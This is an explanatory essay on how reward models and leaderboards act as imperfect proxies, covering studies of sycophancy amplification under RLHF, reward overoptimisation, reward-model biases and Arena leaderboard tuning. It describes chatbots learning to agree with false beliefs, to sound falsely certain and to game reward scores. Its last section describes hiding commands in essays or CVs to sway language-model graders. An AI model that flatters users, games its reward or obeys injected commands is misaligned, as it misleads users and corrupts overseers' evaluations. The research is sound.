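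Agreement with the user can also raise the score because raters may really prefer it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that raters may favour an answer because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) A reward model that learns this preference has predicted its raters correctly. The mistake was to treat the raters' choices as a measure of quality, and collecting more choices from the same raters won't fix it.

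Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without giving it a higher average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones only if the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) is positive, where P is the chance that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is dangerous, only 1% of the time. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the correction scores slightly higher than the average agreeing answer. A developer who picked the highest-scoring answer would still get one that agrees.

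### What training against the score does

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, developers instead change the chatbot's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the ideal case, the chance of each answer after training is proportional to

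original chance × e^(s × r)

where s is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers originally agree with a user's false belief. The share changes as follows:

| Strength s | Agreeing answers score one point more | Agreeing answers score one point less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% |

A one-point lead means raters prefer agreement in 73% of comparisons, but at a strength of 3 the chatbot agrees 90% of the time. Training can therefore exaggerate the raters' bias.

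Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. With best-of-n sampling, agreement rose on those prompts as n grew and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the direction of the score's bias determines which way behaviour changes.

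Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of what happens to quality. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the comparisons. When they optimised a chatbot against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

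For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a / (2b). At twice that distance it is back where it started, so the optimisation has wasted the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted what would happen up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with log d in place of the last d fitted better. Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the decline less severe.

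A proxy that merely shares a cause with quality can't easily explain why quality fell. Gao and colleagues expect optimising such a proxy to waste effort without lowering quality, just as swapping stoves leaves roofs unchanged. They think quality fell mainly because optimisation pushed answers beyond the range the reward model had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that. In other experiments, they had seen chatbots write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

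The experiment's gold score was itself a model's output, so the experiment couldn't measure mistakes that human raters make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall without a separate reward model, when developers trained chatbots directly on the comparisons, and correcting for length did not fix it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the amount of data limits the gain. In their model, the true improvement can grow only about as fast as

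√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation can't help and may do harm. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although a plain logarithm of M did almost as well. Either way, extra data brings quickly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

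### Biases in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a standard ranking and one older model. To test for a bias toward agreeing with the user, they took questions that each model could answer and added a user's suggestion. An ideal reward model would never prefer a wrong suggestion and would always prefer a right one.

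| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Preferred the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The newer models did better overall, but even the best of them accepted about a quarter of the wrong suggestions. All five also penalised expressions of doubt. Their accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain even when it wasn't.

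The results for length show that developers can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues had a language model lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The older reward model favoured the longer versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that preference, gave the longer versions lower scores and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

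Scores also depended slightly on whether an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, so the biases may be larger or smaller for advice or creative writing.

### Removing a bias without creating another

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for wordy answers and for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a length of one to get a direction p. They then removed the part of every list that lay along that direction:

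new h = h − (p · h) × p

In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate test set. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for doubt. But it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage, presumably because the models represent the two kinds of agreement similarly.

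Even a successful correction can replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with 3 billion weights against one of these reward models and deducted points for length. At the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. When the chatbot was trained without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both shifts.

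The likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further trains the chatbot to drop them. Similarly, if an insurer deletes cooking fuel from its model, electricity use may then account for much of the discount. The penalty may also have removed useful content along with the padding, which would explain the lost accuracy more simply. The experiment covered one chatbot and one reward model, with four training runs for each setting.

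Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can't use scores on a fixed set of test answers to distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training changes the chatbot's answers, and the fixed set doesn't show what the new ones are like. The researchers recommend optimising against the corrected reward model and then measuring the length, confidence, agreement and accuracy of the resulting answers.

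None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all this evidence. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of these failures appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues ran their own tests. One of the two was the method from *One Bias After Another*, which several of the same researchers had developed. It still improved results with four of five reward models. For twelve others, the developers had shown that quality rose after optimisation but had not checked for enough side effects. The remaining thirteen had no measurement of quality after optimisation.

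### How a chatbot differs from a household

An owner in Disasterland buys an electric stove only if the discount exceeds its cost of 200 a year. A chatbot in training loses nothing by adding three paragraphs, so developers can't discourage padding just by making the reward for it smaller. The KL penalty adds a deterrent, but its size depends only on how unusual an answer would have been for the original chatbot. If careful corrections and empty flattery were equally rare before training, the penalty would be the same for both. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

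A chatbot also has far more options than a household choosing between two kinds of stove. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that the reward model vastly overrates. A developer who reads 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing such an answer. Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 answers, the largest number Gao and colleagues used, would include at least one more than 99% of the time, and would probably choose it. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly every ordinary answer and still fail under heavy optimisation.

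The chatbot also doesn't have to intend to game the score. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they score well, even if the chatbot has no information about the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

Developers have one advantage over the insurer, which can't take back stoves its customers have already bought. Developers control both the score and the system that responds to it, so if they have another way to measure quality, they can stop training when quality peaks or go back to an earlier version of the chatbot.

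### Tuning a model for a public leaderboard

The companies that build chatbots are more like the Disasterland investor, because they have money at stake and can plan how to raise a score. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. It began as a university research project in 2023, and by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was earning $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

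In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, so the best score reflects luck as well as quality. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

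Arena replied that the margins of error of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose its best score benefits from this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11. The highest of 27 scores for identical models would on average be about two standard deviations, or a little over 20 points, too high.

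More votes would reduce this advantage. Arena estimates that it would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in after release. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggests larger gains, but their article gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena's estimate seems more reliable for the advantage that comes from luck alone, though a score can attract publicity before new votes remove that advantage.

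Fresh votes don't correct for real differences in how well the versions suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models scoring between them. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if the voters reward what other users need. If they also reward confidence or agreement, choosing the winner among many versions favours those traits, just as optimising against a reward model does.

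Training on data from the site can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. It is still fair evidence that a developer can raise a model's score on one kind of test without improving the model much in general.

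Singh and colleagues also say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions, while Arena says any developer could, under a policy it published in March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on its reputation for fairness. Arena did plan one useful change. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

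*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that people could manipulate rankings through the votes they cast, the models they entered or the prompts they chose, though it tested this on stored Arena data, not on the live site. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that a shared leaderboard can lead competitors to invest in the same capabilities. Users whose needs differ from the typical voter's could then be served less well, even if nobody cheats.

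A Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), says that Arena has gone beyond ranking models by preference and added a ranking for whether they take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. These faults are closer to what users care about than style is, but a developer can tune a model to this ranking too.

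### Writing for an automated grader

Students and job applicants can also learn what raises their marks from a scoring program. Older automated essay graders, which didn't use language models, could give an essay a higher mark for repeating its own text. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a newer grader, based on a language model, that marks written responses to scenarios. Padding a response with a restatement of the scenario had little effect, and duplicating text generally lowered the mark. The sophistication of the writing also had fairly little effect, whereas earlier studies had found that spelling errors changed human graders' marks considerably. Replacing human graders with a program therefore doesn't always increase a proxy's effect on the score.

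This test covered only one grader and a few simple tricks. A student could use a language model to write in whatever style scores well, much as applicants on Freelancer.com used one to tailor their cover letters. If the grader were available for practice, a student could also test many drafts, bringing the number of options tried closer to the number a chatbot tries in training.

A grader that follows written instructions may also follow commands hidden in the text it grades. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that students could hide such commands in their essays, for example asking for a high mark, and recommends testing for this. An applicant could do the same in a CV. The command is meant to replace the grader's instructions with the writer's own, whereas padding makes the text resemble a good essay or CV. A grader that was a better judge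 of writing could therefore still follow the command.
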